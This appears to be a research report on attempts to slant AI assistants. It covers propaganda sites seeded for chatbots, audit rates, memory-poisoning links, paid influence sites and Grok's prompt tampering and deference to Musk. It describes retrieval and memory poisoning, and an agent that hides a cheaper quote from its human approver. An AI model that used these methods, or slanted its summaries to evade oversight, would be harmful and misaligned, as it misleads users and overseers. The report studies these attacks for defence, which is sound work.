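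A general warning doesn't require detecting manipulation, and Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that it may work almost as well without naming a motive. But it would also appear above honest answers. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), people talked to ChatGPT about their misconceptions and gave them up less when they perceived it as biased. A warning that makes people resist a manipulated assistant could therefore also make them resist a correction they need. Smith and colleagues cite research on how people stop noticing security warnings they see often, so repetition may weaken a general warning too.

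### People who supervise agents

Suppose the hospital's agent no longer just recommends pumps but drafts the order, and a finance director has to approve it. She is there to catch mistakes, including planted ones. For the agent to be caught, two things have to happen:

P(caught) = P(examines the request) × P(recognises the problem | examines it)

Approval fatigue lowers the first factor, and automation bias lowers the second. A summary that omits the relevant facts can reduce the second factor almost to zero, even for a very careful reader.

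In a made-up example, a director examines a quarter of the approval requests and recognises 40% of the slanted ones she examines, so she catches 10% of all the slanted requests. If the agent asks for approval half as often and she uses the same time to examine half of the requests, she will catch 20%. But if the summary omits B's lower price and she has no other source for it, reading every request won't help her.

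The evidence on automation bias comes from simpler tasks. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes three experiments in which people classified images of tissue samples in a simulated medical diagnosis, using recommendations from a fictitious AI system. The researchers tested whether participants would follow noticeably wrong advice, and whether they would repeat its errors afterwards without the AI. As the title indicates, participants took on the system's bias.

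*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) used a similar task, with 60 assisted classifications followed by 25 unassisted ones. In its first experiment, some participants learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was right 80% of the time, and others nothing about its accuracy. The paper's three experiments tested whether warnings about errors made people judge the recommendations more critically, and according to the title, such warnings reduced the bias people acquired. The warnings were about mistakes rather than motives, which suits a task where each answer is right or wrong. But a director who checks the order for mistakes may find none, because A's pumps exist, the price is correct and the alarms work as described.

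The tissue experiments are also an easy case for a supervisor in one respect, because participants could compare each recommendation with the image. Someone who approves an order from a summary sees only what the agent included. An engineer who approves a command she doesn't understand is in much the same position.

There is little direct evidence on approvals. None of the experiments above had anyone approve or reject an agent's actions, and none measured how vigilance declines over weeks of routine requests. It is therefore unknown how often a tired supervisor would fall for one of Franklin and colleagues' human-in-the-loop traps, and the figures for book buyers and essay writers can't be used to estimate it.

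A company that runs agents would learn little from how often people click "approve" alone. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect supervisor approves 99.9% of them and one who never reads anything approves 100%. To tell the two apart, the company would have to insert harmless test requests with known faults and count how many its staff reject. The faults should include omissions as well as errors, such as a request to order pumps from supplier A that leaves supplier B's cheaper quote out of the summary.

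## Audits of deployed chatbots for planted propaganda

Researchers in the experiments above created the slant themselves, whereas auditors of deployed chatbots ask them about propaganda that someone else has published and count how often the answers repeat it. Most of this work concerns Russia, and much of it concerns a single network of websites.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network had about 150 websites in early 2025, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites look independent of one another but republish the same material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. By December, the network had more than 200 sites, according to NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025). The sites use dozens of languages. The American Sunlight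 Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated that they published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

The German public broadcaster NDR analysed the network's German edition, and Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, summarises the results. The edition has published over 800,000 articles since June 2023, and 80% of its sources are Telegram channels. In June 2026 it published about 100 articles a day, compared with an average of about 730 a day over the three years. It seems to have slowed a great deal, so figures from 2024 may overstate the network's current activity.

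The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for what it thought the network was doing. It found the sites so awkward to use that they seemed unlikely to be meant for human readers. One of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to web traffic data cited by The Decoder. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Moscow and makes propaganda there, telling Russian officials that with such narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

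None of this proves that the network publishes for machines. A cheap automated operation whose owner is paid for volume could also produce a badly designed site with few readers. Dougan's part in the network is uncertain, and propagandists have reason to exaggerate their influence to their funders. The American Sunlight Project's own researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The leaked plans of Russian contractors, covered in the next section, are more direct evidence of what such operations are for.

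A co-chief executive of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, said that the network had published about 18,000 articles on each of its false claims. That figure is close to the network's 3.6 million articles divided by the 207 false claims NewsGuard had found. If he calculated it that way, it is too high, because the network copies whatever state media publish, and many of those articles must be about other things.

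### What the auditors asked and counted

Sadeghi and Blachez's March 2025 audit for NewsGuard started the public argument. They tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers and, according to The Decoder, debunked them in 48% and gave no clear answer in 18%.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, 2025). On one day in April 2025, they put 13 questions to four chatbots from Manchester and Bern, ran each chatbot four times in each city, and coded the 416 answers by hand. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the link to support a false claim. The chatbots NDR tested cited Pravda sites for 2 of 30 questions, though with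 so few questions the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, looked beyond the Pravda network and counted citations of any source attributable to the Russian state, including official channels and covert operations. Such citations appeared in 18% of 300 answers, though only two links in the whole study led to Pravda sites.

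*GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026), a report for the British think tank Demos, examines the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which poses as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries, founded it, and both the US and the EU have sanctioned it. The researchers drew 50 claims from ten of its articles, such as the claim that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products, and tested five models on them in English, German and French. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) gives the total as 3,000 answers, or four for each combination of claim, model and language.

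*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers served the operation's purposes, either by endorsing its claims or by repeating them uncritically as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way, and 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions.

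The highest rates come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). GDI deliberately chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover, then counted how often two current models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, repeated a contested or false claim.

The initiative Policy Genome asked six models about seven Russian narratives in three languages, as 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне* describes. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American research institute, examined state-aligned media in chatbot answers about global conflicts in its study "AI-Amplified Narratives: Measuring Propaganda in LLM Citations". FDD's *Surveying foreign influence in AI tools* (2026) names the study, and AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports its main result.

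| Audit | Systems | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Ten chatbots | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Repeating the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Four chatbots | 13, of which ten were narrow | Confirming a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Four chatbots | 15 on the war in Ukraine, in five languages | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
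| NewsGuard, December 2025 | Ten chatbots | 30 on false claims from Russian operations | Repeating the claim | 20% |
| Policy Genome | Six models | Seven narratives in three languages | Supporting Russian propaganda | None for four Western models; 86% for Yandex's Alice in Russian |
| FDD | Major AI platforms | Global conflicts | Citing state-aligned media | 57% |
| Miller and colleagues | Five models | 50 claims in three languages | Endorsing a claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
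| NDR | Chatbots | 30 | Citing the Pravda network | 7% |
| GDI | Two models | Subjects chosen as data voids | Repeating a contested or false claim, with or without a caveat | 70% and 71% |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the gap between 5% and 70% comes from scoring. GDI asked both models whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Claude answered that Russian state media, quoting the defence ministry, had reported the capture, and that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counts this as a repeated claim, even though a reader would learn where the story came from.

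GDI also reports how often a model presented a repeated claim as true: 28% of the time for Claude and 48% for Mistral. As shares of all their answers about contested or false claims, these are

Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 0.20

Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 0.34

Counting only confirmation, as Alyukov and colleagues did, lowers GDI's rates from about 70% to 20% and 34%. A looser rule would raise the Harvard figure of 5%. Alyukov and colleagues did not count as support about ten answers that presented Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports". Miller and colleagues probably would have counted them, which would bring the Harvard figure to about 7%.

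Citation counts can overstate or understate how much a chatbot relies on propaganda. A chatbot that cites the Russian foreign ministry to show what Russia claims has done nothing wrong, but the citation still adds to a rate like FDD's 57%. A chatbot can also take a claim from a page without linking to it. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so GDI's analysts had to read the answers to see which sources Claude had used.

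The choice of subject explains much of the remaining difference between the audits. In the Harvard study, 14 of the 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow questions that NewsGuard had written, and the other 20 came from the researchers' own questions about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. The three broad questions, on claims that reputable media had widely debunked, produced none. GDI asked only about narrow subjects, so its result shows what happens once someone has reached a data void. It doesn't measure how often chatbots go wrong on ordinary questions about Ukraine.

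Leading questions raise the rate too. Maristany de las Casas asked about each subject in three ways. On Ukrainian recruitment, for example, the neutral question was whether Ukraine had trouble recruiting soldiers, and the biased one was when it would surrender, given its recruitment problems. The "malicious" one, supposedly from a journalist, was a demand for examples of men forced off the street into the army. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones. The headline figure of 18% is the average of these, so a different mix of questions would have changed it. NewsGuard's prompts may have been more leading still. According to flyingpenguin's critical blog post *Haversack of RAG*, NewsGuard confirmed to Swiss reporters that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question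 to be counted.

The evidence on whether results differ by language is mixed. In a NewsGuard audit of ten chatbots in seven languages, summarised by MediaWell, the failure rate was 55% in Russian, 43% in English and about 34% in French. But NewsGuard counted refusals to answer as failures, so part of the difference may come from chatbots refusing more often in some languages. Maristany de las Casas found Russian sources in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in German and French, a difference that could easily be chance. That study did not test Russian. In Policy Genome's audit, which asked seven questions per language, the Chinese model DeepSeek supported Russian propaganda in two of its Russian answers (29%) and in none of its English or Ukrainian ones.

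Policy Genome's most extreme case was Alice, an assistant made by the Russian company Yandex. Alice repeated Kremlin narratives in six of its seven Russian answers and refused to answer six of the seven questions in English. It once produced a truthful answer about the massacre at Bucha and then replaced it with a refusal. This points to a filter on the finished answer rather than planted web pages. Only Yandex or someone with access to its systems could have installed such a filter.

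Finally, audits differ in which version of a chatbot they test. Alyukov and colleagues used the ordinary websites of the four chatbots. OpenAI objected, in comments to Nilsson-Julien, that the Demos researchers had used a model that it had since retired and had offered only to developers, never in ChatGPT. Mistral likewise distinguished its raw models from its finished product, which has its own checks. The version tested also affects whether and when the system searches the web.

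Averages across products also obscure large differences between them. Gemini produced 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims in the Harvard study, and Copilot produced nearly all the links to Pravda sites, so close to a third of Copilot's answers must have contained one. The same product's answers can also vary from one attempt to the next. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the answers ranged from "no evidence" to an unqualified statement that Russia held the village.

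### Data voids or grooming

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that their results reflect gaps in reliable coverage rather than successful grooming. The network's sites appeared only in answers about subjects that hardly anyone else had covered, whereas they should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions if the network had influenced the chatbots in general. The network also does not seem to choose its subjects to exploit such gaps, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the same events.

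This is good evidence that the network does not broadly influence the chatbots. It is weaker evidence against grooming, because a deliberate campaign is also most likely to work in a void. Riddle, an online publication about Russia, makes a similar argument that the Harvard results are compatible with NewsGuard's. A network that republishes everything will also fill many voids without targeting them.

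A fabricated event creates a data void, at least for a while. Newspapers don't report that a village has not fallen, so when someone falsely claims that it has, the only pages about the claim that day are those that assert it. Lawfare describes how false stories that pass through enough fringe outlets end up in the material that AI systems summarise. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone could create voids artificially, though they don't think this happened in their data.

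The distinction still matters for how worried to be. A chatbot can mislead someone in this way only if the person asks a very specific question on a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards fail. Few people ask about Volnoye. The purchasing manager who asks about infusion pumps is more at risk, because even her ordinary question is about a subject with very little coverage.

### Training or live search

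The page from the Alliance for Securing Democracy states that the network's content enters the training data of major chatbots, but Sadeghi and Blachez, whose audit it cites, wrote about the data that chatbots retrieve. Neither their audit nor most of the others could have shown whether the content reached chatbots through training or retrieval. When a chatbot repeats a false claim, the claim may have come from the weights *w*, from a page in the rest of the input *c*, or from the question *q* itself, if the model accepted its premise.

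A link shows that a page was probably in the input, but not that the page changed the answer. A missing link shows little, because Claude sometimes searched without citing anything. flyingpenguin criticizes the Demos report for attributing its results to "RAG poisoning", the manipulation of what a model retrieves from the live web. The models might instead have learned the claims in training, and the researchers did not check whether they had.

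The report's evidence of intent has a similar weakness. Miller writes that 98% of the operation's pages allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. flyingpenguin points out that a common WordPress plugin applies this setting automatically, and that Demos's own page about the report has the same setting.

A better audit would vary one source of influence at a time. It would need claims of three kinds, all in the same neutral wording:

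- Claims that the network published well before the model's training data ends.
- Claims that it first published after that date, which cannot be in the weights.
- Control claims that the auditors invented and never published, which can be neither in the weights nor on the web.

The auditors would ask the model about each claim with search off and with search on. Suppose, hypothetically, that with search off it affirms 12% of the old claims and 9% of the controls. Most of that 12% then comes from the model's tendency to agree with the question, and at most 3 points could come from training on the network's pages. If it affirms 9% of the recent claims with search off and 30% with search on, retrieval accounts for the 21-point difference. The controls would have to resemble the real claims closely, since a model may be more likely to affirm some falsehoods than others.

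Even the 3 points would not establish that the Pravda network was responsible, because the model's training data may have included the same claim from a state news agency's site. Measuring the network's contribution would require training two models that differ only in whether their data include the network's pages. Only a developer could do that at full scale, although Waight and colleagues did something similar for Chinese state news with a smaller model. Outsiders can at least search open training sets for the network's text.

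The date of a claim can sometimes show whether a chatbot's answer drew on training data or live search. Claude traced the Volnoye story to reports of 19 July 2026, and Mistral dated its own answer to August. The story was almost certainly too recent to be in either model's training data, so it almost certainly came from live search.

### How many people see such answers

The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* moves from test questions to actual use. It estimates that people in the EU receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" chatbot answers about Ukraine each month. The estimate multiplies five numbers for each country and adds up the results:

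answers = population × share who use chatbots for news × share of interest in Ukraine × prompts per visit × 0.18

The share of people who use chatbots for news comes from the Reuters Digital News Report of 2025. Multiplying that share by the population gives the number of news-related visits a month, assuming each of these people makes one. The share of those visits that concern Ukraine comes from Google Trends, which measures the relative popularity of search terms, and the average number of prompts per visit comes from a usability study. The last factor, 18%, is the citation rate that Maristany de las Casas found.

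Dividing the total number of influenced answers by 0.18 gives 2.8 million answers about Ukraine each month, influenced or not. For Germany, the estimate is 126,710 influenced answers, or about 704,000 in all. The project's figures imply that about 4% of Germans, or 3.3 million people, use chatbots for news. Each of them would then receive an average of about one answer about Ukraine every five months. That seems very low for people who get news from a chatbot, and the likely reason is that the estimate assumes one visit a month. If they visited once a week, the total would be about four times as large.

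The weakest factor, however, is the 18%. It is the share of answers to researchers' questions that cited a Russian source, and two-thirds of those questions were slanted, but the project uses it as the share of ordinary answers that Russia has influenced. The total falls to about 308,000 with the 11% rate for neutral questions, to 140,000 with the 5% of answers that supported false claims in the Harvard study, and to about 28,000 with the 1% that cited Pravda links in support. None of these rates comes from real conversations, so none is clearly the right one.

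The American Sunlight Project calls its estimate a conservative baseline because it undercounts visits. But other errors make the estimate too high, and nobody knows which errors are larger. A range from tens of thousands to a few million would reflect this uncertainty better than a six-digit figure.

Web traffic offers a rough check on the 500,000 figure. 24 Канал's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports an analysis in which chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned or pro-Kremlin sites in the last quarter of 2025, or about 100,000 a month. If one reader in 100 clicked on such a link, which is a guess, 10 million answers a month would have contained one. The 10 million covers all subjects and countries, not just Ukraine and the EU, and some of the visitors may have asked for the Russian outlet RT by name. Still, it gives no reason to think that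 500,000 is too high a count of answers with Russian links. Claude alone sent almost a tenth of the visits that one Pravda site received through links, so chatbots now bring human readers to pages that supposedly weren't meant for them.

A reader exposed to propaganda is not necessarily persuaded by it, and none of these audits measured *d*, the effect on the person, or recorded what any reader believed before and after. An audit measures at most the combined result of the first three links in the chain from planted text to a changed decision, and only for questions that the auditor chose. Slanted search results did change opinions in the ranked-choice voting experiment, but someone who asks whether Ukraine sells human flesh as meat may already have a view of the war, and an answer that attributes the claim to Russian officials may make her less likely to believe it.

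### Excluding known sites

The most common proposal is to keep a list of sites that belong to state operations and remove them from what a chatbot retrieves. Maristany de las Casas recommends that AI companies build a shared, regularly updated list, then block the sites or label them with their owner and background. GDI and NewsGuard have tested versions of this, with different results.

NewsGuard protected a model with a filter based on its ratings of 35,000 publishers and a feed of debunked claims. Whenever a question or answer matched a claim in the feed, the model also received the debunk. On 30 prompts about Russian false claims, the protected model repeated none of the claims, while ten ordinary chatbots repeated them 20% of the time. A model with a true failure rate of 20% would pass all 30 prompts only about once in 800 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But NewsGuard compared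 its system with other companies' products, not with the same model unprotected. It also sells both datasets, and it tested them on the kind of claims its analysts already track, so the test doesn't show how well the system handles new claims that have no debunk yet.

GDI tested a list of 191 sites as a filter, without debunks, in matched answers from Claude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, though the sample is too small to rule out a change of 20 percentage points. Filtering out almost all the sites produced no sign of better answers, which suggests that NewsGuard's debunks had more effect than its filter.

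One explanation is that the claims remain available on other sites. ChatGPT cited an RT article in three languages from azerbaycan[.]com, which had reposted it. Miller counted 437 different links to the Foundation to Battle Injustice's content across a group of sites that repeat one another. Copying a page to a new address takes almost no effort, whereas someone has to find that address and decide whether it belongs on the list. Filtering also doesn't fill gaps in the available information, so the model may fall back on the premise of the question.

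Exclusion can remove useful information too. Claude's careful answer about Volnoye depended on reading the state agencies' reports and noticing that no one else had confirmed them. Without those reports, it could not have told the user where the story came from. GDI considers it acceptable to cite a sanctioned site as long as the answer names the source and puts the claim in context. Labeling official statements therefore seems better than blocking them, but excluding a site that only copies other sites removes little information.

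People also disagree about who should draw up the list. flyingpenguin sees the Demos proposals as a route to state censorship. EU sanctions already restrict some outlets, but Maristany de las Casas asks the European Commission to clarify how the sanctions apply when a chatbot cites one of those outlets. A list limited to sites that governments have formally attributed to an operation would be easier to defend than one that covers everything "state-aligned", but it would miss more.

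Alyukov and colleagues instead suggest that search engines warn users, and the chatbots that rely on search results, when a query hits a data void, and that they work with news organisations to publish reliable material on those topics in advance. This would help against any publisher, including supplier A's consultant, whose reviews would never appear on a list of Russian propaganda sites. But it is slow and expensive, and journalists can't cover a claim, such as that a village has been captured, before anyone makes it.

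## Documented attempts and incidents

Experiments test what an adversary could do with an AI assistant, and case reports add who has tried and how. Case reports provide less evidence of the effects, because the people who uncover an attempt can seldom measure how much it changed the assistant's answers, let alone anyone's decisions.

### The Social Design Agency's plans

The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a private Moscow company that the US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, Bloomberg, 2026) examines 73 leaked SDA files dated May 2023 to April 2026. The files describe plans to create reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to influence search engines and chatbots. The plans therefore relied on public text that chatbots might retrieve or be trained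 on.

The files mix plans, targets and claims of work already done, and Baker and Bengani could check only some of them.

| In the leaked files | What Baker and Bengani found |
|---|---|
| Screenshots of a system that manages 42 websites | Old domain records confirm that all 42 existed, almost all of them at one Russian internet address. |
| A proposal for an Armenian clone of Wikipedia, hosted in Turkey to hide its origin, with 5,000 daily visitors within three months | Three sites with pages copied from Wikipedia. The company hosting one of them had an office in Turkey. No visitor figures. |
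| A German project with 200,000 web pages already created, and a goal of "training" six AI platforms a month on edited articles | No confirmation. The planning document doesn't name the sites. |
| Fake think tanks | A site that rewrites other institutes' work, in one case adding a conclusion that the original paper doesn't contain. |

The link between the Armenian sites and the proposal is circumstantial. The sites were registered in January 2026, but the proposal's metadata is dated 14 April, so the agency would have had to start work before writing the proposal. It is also unclear what "training" a platform means, since an outsider can't train ChatGPT. The word could cover anything from publishing pages for crawlers to pasting articles into conversations.

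Baker and Bengani describe no chatbot answer that drew on any of these sites. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) does report that pages from the Pravda network got into Common Crawl, so these sites could reach chatbots the same way. A lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation doubted that a clone of Wikipedia could last without many editors updating it. Lasting matters less if the clone is meant for a crawler, which may need to visit only once. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, was more worried about smaller languages, where AI companies may have too few specialists to spot manipulative sources.

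The case became public through leaked files, which most likely came from a hack, according to First Channel News' *Kremlin hybrid campaigns against Armenia and European countries*. Most of the files carry no SDA logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg that they looked genuine, and the domain records would be hard to fake. Chatbots were only one part of the agency's work. The files also cover street protests and sabotage, according to JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia*.

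The agency measured its success in social media views. It counted 10.6 million for a false story that the Armenian prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had bought a villa in France, including 2 million on its own contractors' posts. These figures don't measure whether the story changed anyone's beliefs. Pashinyan won June's election decisively. The agency's efforts may have lost him some votes, but nobody has shown that they did, through chatbots or otherwise.

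### Israel's disclosed contracts

Israel has paid openly for similar work. In August 2025 it hired Clock Tower X, a firm run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. Responsible Statecraft put the contract at $6 million and quoted a clause promising websites that would "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, the firm has set up at least 11 sites that look independent but state that the firm runs them on Israel's behalf. Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that he was trying to influence chatbots, and said that he was correcting false claims and had disclosed everything in his filings.

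Reports disagree about whether Israel's campaign to influence AI chatbots works. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) says it does, citing disinformation experts who reviewed its analysis of chatbot queries and training data. Democracy Now!'s *Trump’s Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026) describes how Drop Site asked a chatbot whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. The chatbot answered "Yes", with one of Parscale's sites as the top source. But the Washington Examiner couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the network. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes a ChatGPT search that used wording from one of the sites but didn't cite any of them. Parscale's team told Axios it was seeing success but declined to publish data.

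These results are compatible, because a site can come up for one question and not for another. The "Yes" shows that at least one site appeared among a chatbot's sources, but not that it changed the answer.

Drop Site puts the price at $46.5 million. In a June filing with the US Department of Justice, Clock Tower X (2026) listed seven monthly fees of $4.5 million, or $31.5 million in all, under the heading "Digital Advertising". Those fees, the original $6 million and a later agreement that the Washington Examiner puts at $9 million add up to $46.5 million, which suggests that Drop Site's figure covers the whole relationship. The original contract also required content for young people on TikTok, YouTube and podcasts, with at least 50 million impressions a month. The price is therefore a poor guide to the scale of the attempt, since the share spent on influencing chatbots is not public.

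A second contractor, the American marketing firm Piro, runs the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that the institute published more than 100 unsigned articles in less than a month. Each headline is the kind of question people ask chatbots, and the site includes a file that makes it easier for language models to read. 404 Media ran three of the articles through a detection tool, which classified everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. Piro advertises a service for influencing what chatbots say about brands, and invoices show that it received $1 million for its work for Israel.

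Every page of the institute's site names the firm responsible, which satisfies the law on foreign agents. But someone who gets a claim from the site through an assistant sees that disclosure only if the assistant includes it. An assistant could omit a "sponsored" label in the same way.

Under Clock Tower X's contract, Israel will judge the firm partly by "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches. Someone may therefore have measured a change in opinion, but no figures are public.

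### Companies that write to assistants' memories

Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* (2026) reports a 60-day review of links to AI assistants in email traffic. The researchers found about 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, that tried to plant a favourable entry in an assistant's memory. The article illustrates this with a hypothetical chief financial officer whose assistant recommended a cloud provider. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, wrongly gives the number of companies as more than 50.

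All 31 were real businesses, including health and financial services companies and a security vendor. Most of the examples Microsoft prints are instructions for the assistant to remember a website as a trusted or authoritative source. The most aggressive ones add whole passages of marketing copy to its memory. Free tools generate such links, so a company needs no technical skill to try this. Supplier A's consultant could add a button to a page about infusion pumps in an afternoon.

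Defences that mark outside text as untrusted don't cover these links, because each link fills in the user's own message and the request appears to come from her. The warning that Pulipaka and colleagues tested did not affect such requests.

Microsoft says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in its own Copilot. It does not report how many people clicked, how many entries assistants saved or how many recommendations changed. Its count also covers only links in email, although the buttons are mostly on websites. The count shows that dozens of companies were trying the technique, but supporting Microsoft's claim that it is already widespread would require counting the websites with such buttons.

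Intent is unusually clear in this case because the instruction is in the link. Nobody knows how long the practice had been going on before Microsoft investigated, and Microsoft's report doesn't measure any effect on users.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

An insider can manipulate an AI assistant without publishing anything. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, answers questions from users of his social network, X. For several hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up the far-right conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics and another about a picture of a dog.

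The next day xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. According to the statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated xAI's policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that whoever made the change had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI gave no motive and, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out, didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

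The instruction is good evidence that someone intended to influence Grok's answers. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the person acted alone, because only xAI has the records. The company had given a similar explanation three months earlier. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that a change in February had stopped Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation, and that xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee.

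Users noticed the May change the same day because it affected answers about baseball. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa would have given them much less reason to suspect anything. Grok also told some users that it had been instructed to treat the genocide as real, although a chatbot's statements about its own instructions aren't reliable evidence.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to tighten its reviews and to have staff monitor the answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders compare versions, but it wouldn't reveal a slant in the weights. The Decoder reports tests from April in which Grok's criticism of Musk and Trump remained softer than before February, although xAI said that the prompt hadn't changed. Further training could explain this, as could ordinary variation between answers. Owners can also alter what an assistant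 retrieves. Lawfare argues that routine decisions about sources can shift an assistant's answers without users noticing, and that ChatGPT appears to have abruptly stopped drawing on Reddit more than once.

None of the reports on the May incident measured its effect on readers. That effect may well have been small, since the replies were obviously out of place.

### Why Grok 4 looked up Musk's views

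xAI released Grok 4 late on a Wednesday in July 2025, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. By Friday, users had found that it sometimes checked what Musk thought before answering a controversial question. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt. As Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes, he asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and told it to answer in one word. The visible log of its reasoning showed a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel".

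Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended. Grok readily recited its system prompt, which didn't mention Musk and instructed it to look for sources representing all sides. He guessed that Grok turned to Musk when asked for its own opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave nearly the same explanation on 15 July, saying that the model reasons that an AI has no opinions, then searches for what xAI or Musk might have said to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt instructing Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

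To decide whether somebody planted the behaviour, an outsider has to compare how well each explanation predicts the evidence. If *E* is the evidence, then

P(planted | *E*) / P(emerged | *E*) = [P(planted) / P(emerged)] × [P(*E* | planted) / P(*E* | emerged)]

Grok's search for Musk's posts is weak evidence by itself, because either explanation predicts it. Other details favour emergent behaviour over deliberate planting. Someone who wanted to make Grok secretly loyal to Musk would be unlikely to have it search for his name in a log that users could read. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, he got a long comparison of both sides. That fits a model that searches for an opinion when asked for its own, whereas a planted slant would probably affect both answers. Another user's log showed Grok searching for its own past statements instead of Musk's, and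 it answered "Palestine".

Observers will differ most on the first ratio on the right, which compares the two explanations before anyone looks at the evidence. Someone who remembers the changes of February and May will start out more suspicious of xAI than someone who regards them as isolated lapses. A possibility between the two is that training rewarded answers that agreed with Musk without anyone intending the model to consult him.

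xAI's remedies don't settle the question. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes a note in the prompt saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". This implies that the cause lay at least partly in the weights, but a planted loyalty and an accidental one would both be there. The records that could distinguish them, such as the training examples and the rules for rewarding answers, belong to xAI, which had not published even the usual technical documentation for the model.

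An outsider could still partly test Willison's explanation by giving Grok 4 a system prompt that names a different maker with a different well-known owner. The explanation would gain support if Grok then looked up the new owner's opinions, but if it kept looking up Musk's, it would be more likely that training had tied it to him in particular. However, the model might disregard the new prompt, and neither Willison nor The Decoder describes such a test.

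The position paper on secret loyalties cites this case. If the behaviour emerged by accident, it would not be a secret loyalty but would still show that a deployed assistant can defer to one person without being told to. The prompt change may have made any remaining deference harder to see, because a model that has learned Musk's views in training can follow them without running a search.

### Comparing the cases

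| Case | Stage | Time to discovery | Evidence of intent | Evidence of changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
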